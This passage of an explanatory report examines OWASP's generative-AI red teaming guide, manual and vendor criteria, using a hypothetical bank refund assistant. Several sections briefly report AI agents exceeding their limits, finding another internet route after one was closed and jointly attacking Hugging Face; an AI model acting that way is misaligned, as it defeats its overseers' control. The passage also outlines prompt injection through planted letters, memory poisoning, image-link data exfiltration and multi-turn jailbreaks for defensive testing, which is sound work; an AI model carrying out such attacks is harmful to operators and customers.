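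The slides do not include the outcome of these talks. They list the two representatives as Weida and Charlie, but neither name appears among the contributors to the finished guide. The person from the Alliance still needed permission to share his material, which included detailed prompts and code. The group scheduled the testing guide for March 2025 and then for May, but OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, the initiative's page as it stood in November 2026, does not list a testing guide.

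The main guide came out seven weeks early. In mid-November, the group planned a public review from 20 December to 31 January and publication on 12 March 2025. Instead, OWASP (2025) announced the guide on 22 January, more than a week before the review was due to end, and version 1.0 is dated 23 January. In the announcement, OWASP asked readers to point out critical risks missing from the guide, so some of the checking was left until after publication.

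### The people behind the guide

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) names 27 contributors and four reviewers but gives no employers or professions. Other public pages fill in a few of these:

| Person | Part in the guide | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Ross | contributor | product security principal at Salesforce, where he tests generative AI and writes exploits |
| Sandy Dunn | contributor, co-founder of the initiative | Boise State University and AI Cyber Advisors |
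| Behnaz Karimi | contributor | a leader of the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project on AI security |
| Steve Wilson | reviewer | chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company |
| Scott Clinton | reviewer | 18 years in the business side of open-source software |

The entries for Ross and Clinton come from CyberRisk Alliance's *Jason Ross* and *Scott Clinton*. Dunn's affiliations come from the OWASP AI Exchange, and Karimi's role comes from its *Connect with us*. Wilson's title comes from a March 2026 press release, so he may have held a different post when he reviewed the guide.

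These five people have backgrounds mostly in security and business, and none of their biographies describes a career in machine learning research. But people who hold posts in OWASP or speak at conferences are most likely to have a public biography, so the five may differ from the other 26, several of whom could be machine learning researchers. OWASP could settle this by printing an affiliation beside each name, as research papers do.

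The guide also lists 106 supporters, which lend "resources and expertise" to the wider project. Only three are universities: the IT University of Copenhagen, the University of Washington and the University of Illinois. Two others, the AI Village and AVID, are communities with an interest in research; AVID collects reports of AI failures. The list includes Google, Microsoft and Cohere, which develop their own language models, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Most of the other supporters are companies that sell software, security or consulting.

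Only three of the 106 listed supporters are universities, but that probably understates researchers' role, since many of them work for companies. The list also doesn't show what each supporter did, so a university where one lecturer joined a call could appear alongside a company that lent several people for months.

The guide also drew on the published research in its references, including Ganguli and colleagues' work with crowdworkers and OpenAI's paper on external testers. The writers could learn a good deal from these, but they would have learnt more from a researcher who read their drafts and pointed out any results they had misunderstood. It isn't clear how many of the people involved could do that.

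### Who runs the initiative now

In March 2025 the foundation promoted the Top 10 project to flagship status, its highest level, and the project became the GenAI Security Project (OWASP, 2025). A year later it had more than 25,000 members, according to OWASP (2026). The red teaming initiative is one of several within the project.

Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone may join a working group, write for it and speak in its discussions, but only the votes of initiative leaders, the core management team and the project's board are binding. Most decisions are made without a vote, by "lazy consensus", which means that a member's proposal passes if nobody objects during a waiting period of at least 72 hours. To start an initiative, members write a short proposal, including a version that costs nothing, and need approval from a majority of the core team and the board. The same two groups elect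 new board members. Newcomers who do a lot of work can therefore gain influence if the existing leaders decide they have earned it.

By March 2026, Jason Ross and Sonu Kumar, who had reviewed the guide, were leading the initiative, according to OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation*. Newcomers could find its members on the messaging service Slack, but the page did not show whether or when they still met. It listed only one meeting, a Tuesday call of the Agentic Security Working Group, which is a different group within the project.

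The initiative now has a workstream for code as well as one for documents. According to a talk announcement on Meetup, the code workstream is led by Felipe Campos Penha, a senior AI engineer at the food company Cargill with a doctorate in physics. His group maintains the GenAI Red Team Lab, a code repository for setting up AI systems in isolation and attacking them with various tools. He is the clearest example of a leader in the initiative who comes from the AI side. The two communities may also find it easier to work together on code than on documents, since an engineer and a penetration tester can run the same attack and see whether it works without first agreeing on what to call it.

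The initiative's later publications include criteria for choosing a red teaming supplier, released in early 2026, and a longer manual, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, dated 20 October 2026.

### The Agentic Research Council

The neighbouring Agentic Security Initiative, which works on the security of AI agents, made a more deliberate attempt to involve researchers. On 4 June 2026, at the trade show Infosecurity Europe, it launched the Agentic Research Council to bring together universities, industry, government and policymakers. Sotiropoulos, who had commented on the 2024 proposal and now co-led the agentic group, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that the group had until then concentrated on security staff and developers. He wanted to include research and "allow the two groups to inform each other", which at the time happened only "in an ad hoc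 fashion".

Sotiropoulos was talking about his own initiative, and the red teaming group may have had closer contact with researchers. But he sat on the board of the whole project, and in 2026 he thought that connection still needed to be built.

The council plans to publish a list of research topics, hold regular working groups and sponsor doctoral work, then turn the results into guidance, tools and standards. It also wants to align academic plans with practitioners' immediate needs. That should produce research that security teams can use, but it might neglect slower questions, such as why a particular jailbreak works, which could take a doctoral student three years to study.

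The council's first topic is what happens when agents interact. In a paper that April, Sotiropoulos and others argued that testing agents one at a time is no longer enough, because agents working together can find new tools and combine them in ways the designers did not foresee. Three months later, OpenAI's agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that the topic was urgent.

The agentic group can also call on a review board of outside experts. OWASP's list of members includes Hyrum Anderson, a senior director of AI engineering at Cisco, and Pete Bryan, a research lead in Microsoft's AI red team. The governance rules let the leaders of any initiative set up a review board, so the red teaming group could ask machine learning researchers to check its drafts without waiting for them to volunteer.

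### Sponsors that sell red teaming

The project began to seek sponsors two months before the guide came out. OWASP (2024) announced the first eleven on 19 November, including HiddenLayer, Lakera and Synack. The working group had discussed borrowing Synack's testers twelve days earlier, though nothing in the documents connects the two events. Nine more sponsors followed in April 2025, including the testing companies Cobalt and SplxAI, according to OWASP (2025). OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* sets the fee at $7,500 to $35,000 a year, depending on the sponsor's size and the level it chooses.

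If the pharmacy uses the guide to decide how much testing to buy, a company that sells red teaming gains when the guide recommends more tests, more frequent tests, or the kind its product does well. Some companies both pay for the project and help write its guidance. In the 2024 announcement, Lasso Security and PromptArmor each described themselves as both contributors to the Top 10 and sponsors of it.

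According to OWASP, sponsors get publicity but no extra influence. The red teaming guide states that they "do not receive special governance considerations". OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* repeats this and lists what they do receive, such as their logo in every publication, badges for their own websites and joint webinars. It also lists research on red teaming language models among the work their money supports.

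This is a good answer to the fear that a company could buy a vote, but it is less convincing about the influence people gain by doing more of the work. A company can pay an employee to spend many hours on a draft, while an academic has to fit it in between lectures. Contributors face no selection process, and under lazy consensus a proposal that favours one kind of product can pass because nobody had time to object. This can happen without bad faith, since someone who builds automated testing tools all day may sincerely believe that everyone needs more automated testing.

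In March 2026 the OWASP project named five former sponsors that larger security firms had bought, and said the acquisitions underlined its frameworks' "foundational role" in shaping the AI security market. The acquisitions don't prove this, since the buyers had many other reasons to want those companies. But if OWASP is right about its influence, a favourable paragraph in its guidance could be worth far more than $35,000 to a company.

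Some evidence suggests that sellers did not control the text. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that OWASP's supplier criteria include warnings against firms that pass off stock jailbreaks as original work or claim complete coverage. Sellers would hardly have wanted those warnings, although an established firm might welcome criteria that its cheaper rivals fail. The guide also needs the experience of companies that test AI systems every day, and excluding them would leave it to people who know less about the work.

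The documents contain no case of a sponsor changing a passage in its own favour. But a reader would have trouble finding one, because the guide does not list its contributors' employers or identify who wrote which part. With that information, the pharmacy could see whether the advice to buy a particular kind of test came from someone who sells it.

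## What the OWASP guidance asks a red team to do

OWASP's January 2025 guide has more than 70 pages of advice for a range of readers, including security staff new to AI, machine learning engineers responsible for security, and executives. OWASP describes it as a primer, and it mostly lists techniques without explaining how to carry them out. In 2026 OWASP added a longer manual and criteria for choosing a red teaming supplier.

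### Security, safety and trust

The guide's three main aims for red teaming are security for the operator, safety for the users, and trust by the users. For example, a bank might have a customer assistant that reads internal documents and can refund fees. A thief who tricks the assistant into paying him threatens the bank's security. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment and she loses money as a result, that is a safety problem. If the assistant often invents rules about fees, customers have good reason not to trust it, even when a particular answer costs them nothing.

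OWASP also tells testers to "expand the definition of adversary to include the model itself". This brings the pharmacy chatbot's ibuprofen answer within red teaming, although nobody attacked the chatbot. The word "adversary" fits that case badly, because a model that makes a mistake doesn't want something and try another route when the first one fails, as a thief would. Elsewhere in the guide, OWASP gives a plainer reason for including such failures when it says that testers should take the perspective of an affected user as well as an attacker's.

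The word "adversary" fits some agents much better. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet in July 2026, its agents found another, as a human intruder might have done. The bank would need different tests for these two kinds of system. It can find wrong deadlines by asking ordinary questions, but to prepare for an agent that exceeds its instructions, it has to check what the agent could reach if it tried.

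OWASP takes a middle position on whether AI and cyber red teaming are one practice. It treats AI red teaming as an addition to the usual stages of a cyber engagement, but accepts that separate teams may do the work. One might test for bias and toxic language, and another for poisoned data and back doors. OWASP advises everyone involved to agree on the scope first, because people may understand "AI red teaming" differently.

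### The four phases at a bank

The guide divides the work into four phases, which cover the model, its implementation, the surrounding system and its use at runtime. Suppose the bank rents its model from a developer. The assistant looks up fee rules and notes on past complaints. It can refund up to $100 by calling a payment tool, and it sends larger refunds to a clerk with a recommendation. The guide does not assign the phases to particular jobs, so the bank has to decide who does what, and the arrangement described here is only one possibility.

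In the model phase, machine learning engineers and a fairness specialist test the model before anyone connects it to the bank's documents or payments. They check where it came from, how easily testers can push it to break its rules, and whether it treats similar customers alike. OWASP recommends asking the same question in different dialects. It cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models made different recommendations about people's employment depending on whether the text was in Standard American English or African American English.

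The guide's appendix includes several measures for this kind of test. Suppose the testers write 500 complaints that all deserve a refund, each in both dialects, and the model recommends a refund for 80% of the complaints in the first dialect and 68% in the second. The "statistical parity difference" is the gap between the two rates, 12 percentage points. The "disparate impact" is their ratio, 0.85. Since every complaint deserved a refund, the gap is also the "equal opportunity difference", which counts only people who should have received the good result. The gap counts as a finding if it is larger than the limit the bank agreed to before the test. The bank can't retrain a rented model, so it might report the problem to the developer, choose another model, or let ordinary software apply the refund rules.

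In the implementation phase, an AI engineer and a security tester examine the instructions, filters and document search that the bank has added. They check whether the filters work as well in Spanish as in English, and whether a customer can get the assistant to quote notes meant only for staff. They also look for documents that outsiders can influence. For example, a customer's complaint letter could carry a prompt injection into the store that the assistant searches. If a planted letter changes how the assistant handles anyone's refund, that counts as a finding. The team that built the assistant would fix the problem, perhaps by keeping customers' letters out of the store or restricting what the assistant may do after reading one.

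Document permissions may cause more trouble than the model does. OWASP describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly used weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model to reach sensitive data. An employee at the bank might have had access to a confidential folder for years without knowing it existed, and an assistant searching on her behalf could find it in seconds.

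The system phase is closest to ordinary security work, so penetration testers could lead it. They look for outdated software, stolen or badly stored passwords, and weaknesses in the connection between the assistant and the payment tool. One test is to send a refund request to the payment tool without going through the assistant. If the tool pays money into an account other than the customer's, the testers have a serious finding, even if nobody has fooled the model. The payments team should fix it by making the tool check every request itself.

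Some flaws need fixes in more than one place. For example, some chat windows automatically load any image whose web address appears in a reply. An attacker who gets the assistant to put a customer's data into such an address can collect the data when the customer's browser requests the image. OWASP recommends both controlling what the model writes and having the surrounding software clean up web addresses, so that one defence still works if the other fails.

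Runtime testing includes the people who work with the assistant. The red team and the bank's fraud staff might give clerks 20 refund recommendations that are plainly wrong. If the clerks approve 18, they are relying too heavily on the assistant, and the refunds manager has to change how they work. Showing them the customer's account before the recommendation might help.

The testers would also try to obtain many refunds just under $100, to see whether anyone notices. OWASP wants monitoring to detect unusual patterns even when each event is below the limit. If a prompt injection attempt triggers no alert, OWASP treats the missing alert as an important finding, and the staff who run the monitoring would have to fix it. Much AI red teaming leaves out these tests of detection, which are part of cyber red teaming.

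OWASP recommends carrying findings from one phase into the next. For example, testers might get a bank's model to agree to a $5,000 refund in the first phase, then find that the payment tool blocks anything over $100. The limit would prevent that theft, but the bank could still have a problem with customers who had been promised $5,000, so the testers should not close the finding just because the payment was blocked.

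### Choosing from the checklists

The phases are a sensible way to divide the work, but the guide gives less help with what to do first. Its checklist for the model phase alone has 68 tasks. Some are clear, such as testing whether the model reveals its developer's instructions. Others, such as "Testing undefined behaviors", are too vague to act on. The implementation checklist also includes "thermal/mechanical prompt attacks" with no explanation.

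A bank that rents its model can't do all 68 tasks properly, because it has no access to the training data or the model's internal parameters. If it worked through the list in order, it might spend its whole budget before testing the payment tool. OWASP tells readers to choose the items that suit them and to start with applications that handle sensitive data or take important actions. This advice helps the bank decide to test the refund assistant before an internal email-sorting tool, but it doesn't rank the tasks within a phase.

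OWASP warns that AI red teaming has limited value in an organisation that hasn't established secure ways of developing software. For example, testing a bank's assistant in three languages would achieve little if its payment tool still had the default password.

The guide also describes how five influential organisations do red teaming, but it calls them only Organizations A to E. Some are easy to recognise. Organization A has had a formal process since 2018 and built an automated framework, which matches Microsoft, and Organization C has a "Preparedness Framework", which is what OpenAI calls its safety policy. Leaving out the names makes the descriptions harder to check. The descriptions are also almost entirely favourable, so the bank can't learn from them which methods failed or weren't worth using.

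### The team and its rules

OWASP's list of essential skills includes machine learning attacks, penetration testing, risk assessment, social science, ethics and technical writing. Few people have all of these, so a small company would have to borrow specialists or hire them for a few days. The guide is inconsistent about which skills a team can do without. The section on mature teams lists social science and ethics as essential, but the quick-start section recommends ethics or compliance specialists only "if possible".

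OWASP wants the red team to work with the department for model risk management. Banks have an advantage here, since many already have such a department for the mathematical models they use in lending and trading. The department's staff are used to asking whether a model is reliable enough for a particular decision. They may know little about prompt injection, but they can help decide how large a gap between dialects is too large.

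The rules of engagement cover the test environment, approved tools, data handling, emergency procedures and ways of undoing damage. They also set ethical limits, such as restrictions on content and on how sensitive subjects are treated. OWASP mostly gives these as headings, so the bank has to fill in the details. For data handling, the bank might require testers to stop and call a named manager if they see a real customer's record. For the test environment, it should require someone to confirm that the assistant can pay refunds only into test accounts. Anthropic and Irregular's misunderstanding about internet access shows why a written rule needs such a check.

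OWASP suggests four levels of severity, which an organisation can replace with its own:

- Critical findings are immediate risks to safety or security and need attention at once.
- High findings have significant ethical or operational effects and need a rapid response.
- Medium findings are notable concerns that need a planned repair.
- Low findings are minor issues to keep track of.

The payment tool that sends money to strangers would be rated critical, and the difference between dialects would probably be rated high. The levels are less helpful for serious failures that happen rarely. Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's balance once in every 5,000 conversations. A tester might dismiss that as a fluke, but a bank that handles 100,000 conversations a month would expect it to happen about 20 times a month.

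For each finding, OWASP asks testers to record the test case, the evidence, the likely impact and a recommended repair. The red team usually leaves the repair to a blue team of defenders or a "purple" team, in which attackers and defenders work together. The bank's risk managers decide what to do about each finding, and the red team tests again after the repair. One complaint about company red teams is that nobody outside can tell what happened to their findings. This procedure would address that complaint only if the bank publishes the outcome or shows it to an auditor.

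### How many attempts are enough

Because the same prompt may fail once and succeed later, OWASP tells testers to repeat their attacks. For example, if a prompt produces a harmful reply "after 15 attempts", testers should flag it as potentially vulnerable. OWASP does not claim that 15 attempts are enough, but hurried readers might still adopt the number as a standard.

If an attack on the bank's system works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, 15 attempts have only a 26% chance of revealing it. The testers would need about 149 attempts for a 95% chance. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what the attack does. Fifteen attempts might be enough to test for a rude reply, but not for an attack that opens another customer's account. The guide does not link the number of attempts to the severity of the harm.

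OWASP says that one successful prompt injection may be enough to show a vulnerability, and it suggests further tests to see whether the result is reproducible. This is good advice because the bank can start protecting the payment tool after the first success while the testers measure how often the attack succeeds.

However, the guide's definition of attack success rate, the percentage of "adversarial inputs" that succeed, could cause confusion. Suppose testers try 100 prompts 15 times each, and ten of the prompts succeed once each. The rate is 10% if they count prompts but 0.7% if they count attempts. Both could fit the definition, so a supplier could report the lower figure and make the assistant look much safer.

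The guide also doesn't set a threshold for passing. OWASP advises the legal, risk and security departments to agree on thresholds, and says in the appendix on metrics that guidance on setting and interpreting them will come later. No single threshold would suit both a bank and a recipe website, but a worked example would have helped. The bank might decide to launch only after 3,000 varied attempts to obtain an unauthorised refund had all failed. Under the usual assumptions, that would rule out a success rate above about 0.1% for attacks of the kinds it tried.

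Some of the suggested metrics, such as the number of tests completed each week and the total number of tokens processed, measure only how busy the team is. A token is a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A team could raise both figures by repeating the same harmless tests. The bank would learn more from OWASP's other measures of success, such as how well repairs work and the rate of false alarms.

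OWASP rightly warns that a model may pass most of an automated tool's tests and still be insecure, or fail them because the tests were designed for a different kind of model. It also asks people to check whether the tool labelled the model's replies correctly. A bank that followed this advice would not approve an assistant based only on a supplier's score.

### Criteria for choosing a supplier

Many companies will buy red teaming because they can't assemble a team with all these skills. In February 2026, OWASP published its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to help buyers distinguish serious testing from services that only try jailbreaks.

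The criteria divide AI products into simple and advanced systems. Simple systems include chatbots and assistants that search internal documents. Help Net Security reports that a supplier should test these with long conversations, different personas and attacks on the document search, and should repeat its attempts because a model may behave differently between sessions. Advanced systems include agents that use tools, remember earlier sessions or work with other agents. For these, the supplier also has to test whether an attacker can plant something in an agent's memory or get an agent with an ordinary user's permissions to use an administrator's tools.

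The refund assistant is an advanced system because it can call the payment tool. The bank should therefore be wary of a supplier that scores only what the assistant writes. If the assistant wrote "I can't refund that" but sent the payment anyway, that supplier would record a successful refusal.

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's signs of a good supplier include original findings, reports that explain the effect on the business, and people who check the most serious results. OWASP also warns against scores whose calculation the supplier won't explain. It advises buyers to ask for logs that let them replay a multi-step attack, and for precise answers about who can see their data and how long the supplier keeps it. The questions about data matter because a supplier that finds a way to extract customers' records may end up with copies of them.

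The German security firm usd reviewed the criteria soon after they appeared, in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). The firm's testers call the guidance solid but find the division between simple and advanced systems too broad, because a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The bank could run into this problem if it launched the assistant without the payment tool. The assistant would look like a simple system but would still read customers' complaints.

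usd also thinks the criteria give automated tools too much prominence and neglect the websites, apps and permissions around the AI. The first criticism is only partly fair, because OWASP expects people to verify serious findings. The second is stronger, since even a supplier that tests every tool call might never look at the bank's mobile app. The 2025 guide covers those components in its system phase, so a buyer who reads only the criteria misses some of OWASP's own advice. usd sells penetration tests of AI systems and therefore benefits if buyers accept both points.

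It also notes that German-speaking customers would normally call most of the services in the document penetration tests. A bank that asks for a "red team" could receive a list of weaknesses when it wanted to know whether its fraud staff would notice a thief. The bank should state in the contract which of these it wants.

### The eight phases of the 2026 manual

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which OWASP published on 20 October 2026, follows the course of an attack more closely than the 2025 guide does. Its eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The methodology covers models, applications, AI agents and systems that accept images or sound.

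NeuralTrust (2026), an AI security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft when it was open for public comment in July. The final version may differ in detail. At the bank, the process in the draft would go roughly like this:

1. In planning and scoping, the bank and the testers agree on goals, skills and rules of engagement.
2. During reconnaissance, the testers work out how the assistant behaves and what protects it. They may be able to infer which family of models it uses from the way it refuses requests.
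3. They map every route by which someone could reach or influence the assistant, including the document store and the payment tool, and compare the map with lists of known threats.
4. They try the attacks, which may include prompt injection, poisoned documents and instructions hidden in images.
5. They test whether a successful attack lasts beyond one conversation, for example by changing the assistant's memory, and whether it can lead to actions the assistant should not be able to take.
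6. They establish what data or money an attacker could have reached, and rate the severity.
7. They report the results to managers, engineers and compliance staff, with enough detail for someone to repeat the tests.
8. They give the defenders a way to detect each attack that worked, and add it to the tests the bank runs whenever it changes the software.

The fifth phase addresses what testing misses when it stops at a single bad reply. If a planted letter gets one improper refund, the bank loses up to $100, but if the letter also leaves a false rule in the assistant's memory, the assistant could keep paying improper refunds after someone deletes the letter.

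The last phase is also more specific than the 2025 guide, which mainly tells teams to repair and retest. Engineers call the repeated checks regression tests because they show whether an old fault has returned. The bank still has to decide how many times to try each attack in a test. If an attack now works 5% of the time, a regression test that tries it once will miss it 95% of the time.

The review by Sinha and colleagues' group found four stages of cyber red teaming that no paper on AI red teaming reported. OWASP's guidance covers most of them:

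| Stage missing from the AI papers | 2025 guide | 2026 manual, as NeuralTrust describes the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | scope, success criteria and rules of engagement | planning and scoping |
| Scanning | part of ordinary red teaming in the system phase | reconnaissance, with an emphasis on the AI system's design and defences |
| Vulnerability analysis | threat modelling and assessment of weaknesses | map of the system, compared with known threats |
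| Exploiting ordinary software | system phase, including remote code execution and supplier software | named attacks mostly target the AI components |

The manual covers the last row least well. NeuralTrust mentions attacks hidden in generated code but gives no example of exploiting an outdated program, such as the copy of FFmpeg that Microsoft's testers found. The 2025 guide may therefore still be the better source for that part of the bank's test.

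OWASP has not settled how much ordinary security work belongs in AI red teaming. Its web page *AI Red Teaming* says that an AI red teamer "does not run a port scan", which is part of the scanning stage missing from the research papers. But the guide's system phase includes standard red teaming of the software around the model. If the bank's AI testers followed the web page, someone else would have to find a forgotten test server that still let anyone call the payment tool.

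The draft manual is more precise about measurement than the guide. According to NeuralTrust, the manual includes attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and pass@k. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches. In red teaming, pass@k can measure the share of attack goals that a tester achieves at least once in k attempts, so a report that uses it properly has to state k. NeuralTrust's account gives no recommended value for k or passing mark.

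### Findings that affect other companies

OWASP asks for clear procedures for escalating serious findings, but in the 2025 guide the findings go to the organisation's own managers and stakeholders. Suppose the bank's testers discover a jailbreak that works on the rented model, whatever instructions the bank gives it. The bank could protect itself by limiting the payment tool, but other banks that rent the same model would remain exposed, and the developer might not find out until one of them lost money.

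The guide sets out no procedure for coordinated disclosure in such a case. It doesn't specify when the bank should contact the developer, how long it should wait before publishing, or what it should do if a flaw can't be fully repaired. OWASP's and NeuralTrust's summaries of the manual describe reporting and remediation for the organisation under test but don't mention disclosure to others.

This gap is surprising in guidance from a security foundation, since disclosure is one of the security practices that Sinha and colleagues most want AI testers to adopt. The bank could partly close the gap during the planning phase. Its contract with the testers could name a contact at the model's developer, specify who will send the report, and allow the testers to warn other affected companies after an agreed time.

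### Who uses the guidance

OWASP (2026) announced in September that its GenAI Security Project community had passed 30,000 members. It also expanded a directory of AI security products to include AI red teaming. OWASP calls an earlier version of its map of the market "widely referenced". These claims suggest considerable interest, but they don't show how many members test AI systems or whether the listed products find flaws.

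Several companies and writers outside OWASP have used the 2025 guide in their own advice. HiddenLayer's *AI Red Teaming Best Practices* recommends using OWASP's Top 10 to decide what to test and the guide's four phases to decide how to test it. Sauter, in *OWASP Red Teaming*, introduces the guide to users of promptfoo, a tool for testing language models. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* summarises the phases and directs readers to the checklists.

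This is better evidence of adoption than a membership count, because these writers have used the guide's ideas in practical advice. But two of the three have commercial links to the work. HiddenLayer sponsors the OWASP project, and the guide lists promptfoo among its recommended tools. None of this shows that teams using the guide find more flaws, or repair them faster, than teams that don't. The bank could get some evidence on this by giving two similar teams the same assistant and the same number of days, but giving only one of them the guide.

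Contributors gain publicity as well. NeuralTrust says that the manual's appendix features Echo Chamber, its technique for wearing down a model's safeguards over a long conversation. NeuralTrust sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when an OWASP manual describes one under the company's name for it. The technique may well deserve its place, since many systems are vulnerable to attacks over several turns.

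Readers may have trouble choosing among OWASP's methods. The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project in the same foundation, gives another series of steps in *AI security testing*, from objectives through threat modelling and attack scenarios to risk assessment. These steps agree in substance with those in the guide and the manual, but a bank that asks a supplier to "follow OWASP" has not said which document it means.

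The GenAI Red Team Lab, the red teaming initiative's code repository announced on Meetup, may be easier to use in training. The bank's penetration testers could practise there on an assistant that handles no real money, and its AI engineers could watch how an attacker gets from a bad reply to the software behind the assistant. They would still have to test the bank's own assistant, because the lab can't reproduce the bank's documents, permissions or clerks.

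Gray Swan, which runs the prize competitions, criticises sellers who rely too heavily on such frameworks. Its *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* describes a salesman who promises to cover every OWASP category but asks nothing about the customer's system. The effect of prompt injection depends on that system. It might make a customer service chatbot give a misleading answer, or make a coding agent that can run commands delete code. Gray Swan competes with these sellers, but OWASP's criteria also warn about claims of complete coverage.

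CSET makes a more general point using the example of a physical bank. Lockpicks help a red team test its doors, but they could arouse suspicion if the team is trying to find out whether employees will let a stranger in. If the tools don't match what the bank most needs to protect, the exercise can leave it with a false sense of security. The same could happen with the refund assistant if a supplier ran every jailbreak in its collection but never asked what the payment tool was allowed to do.
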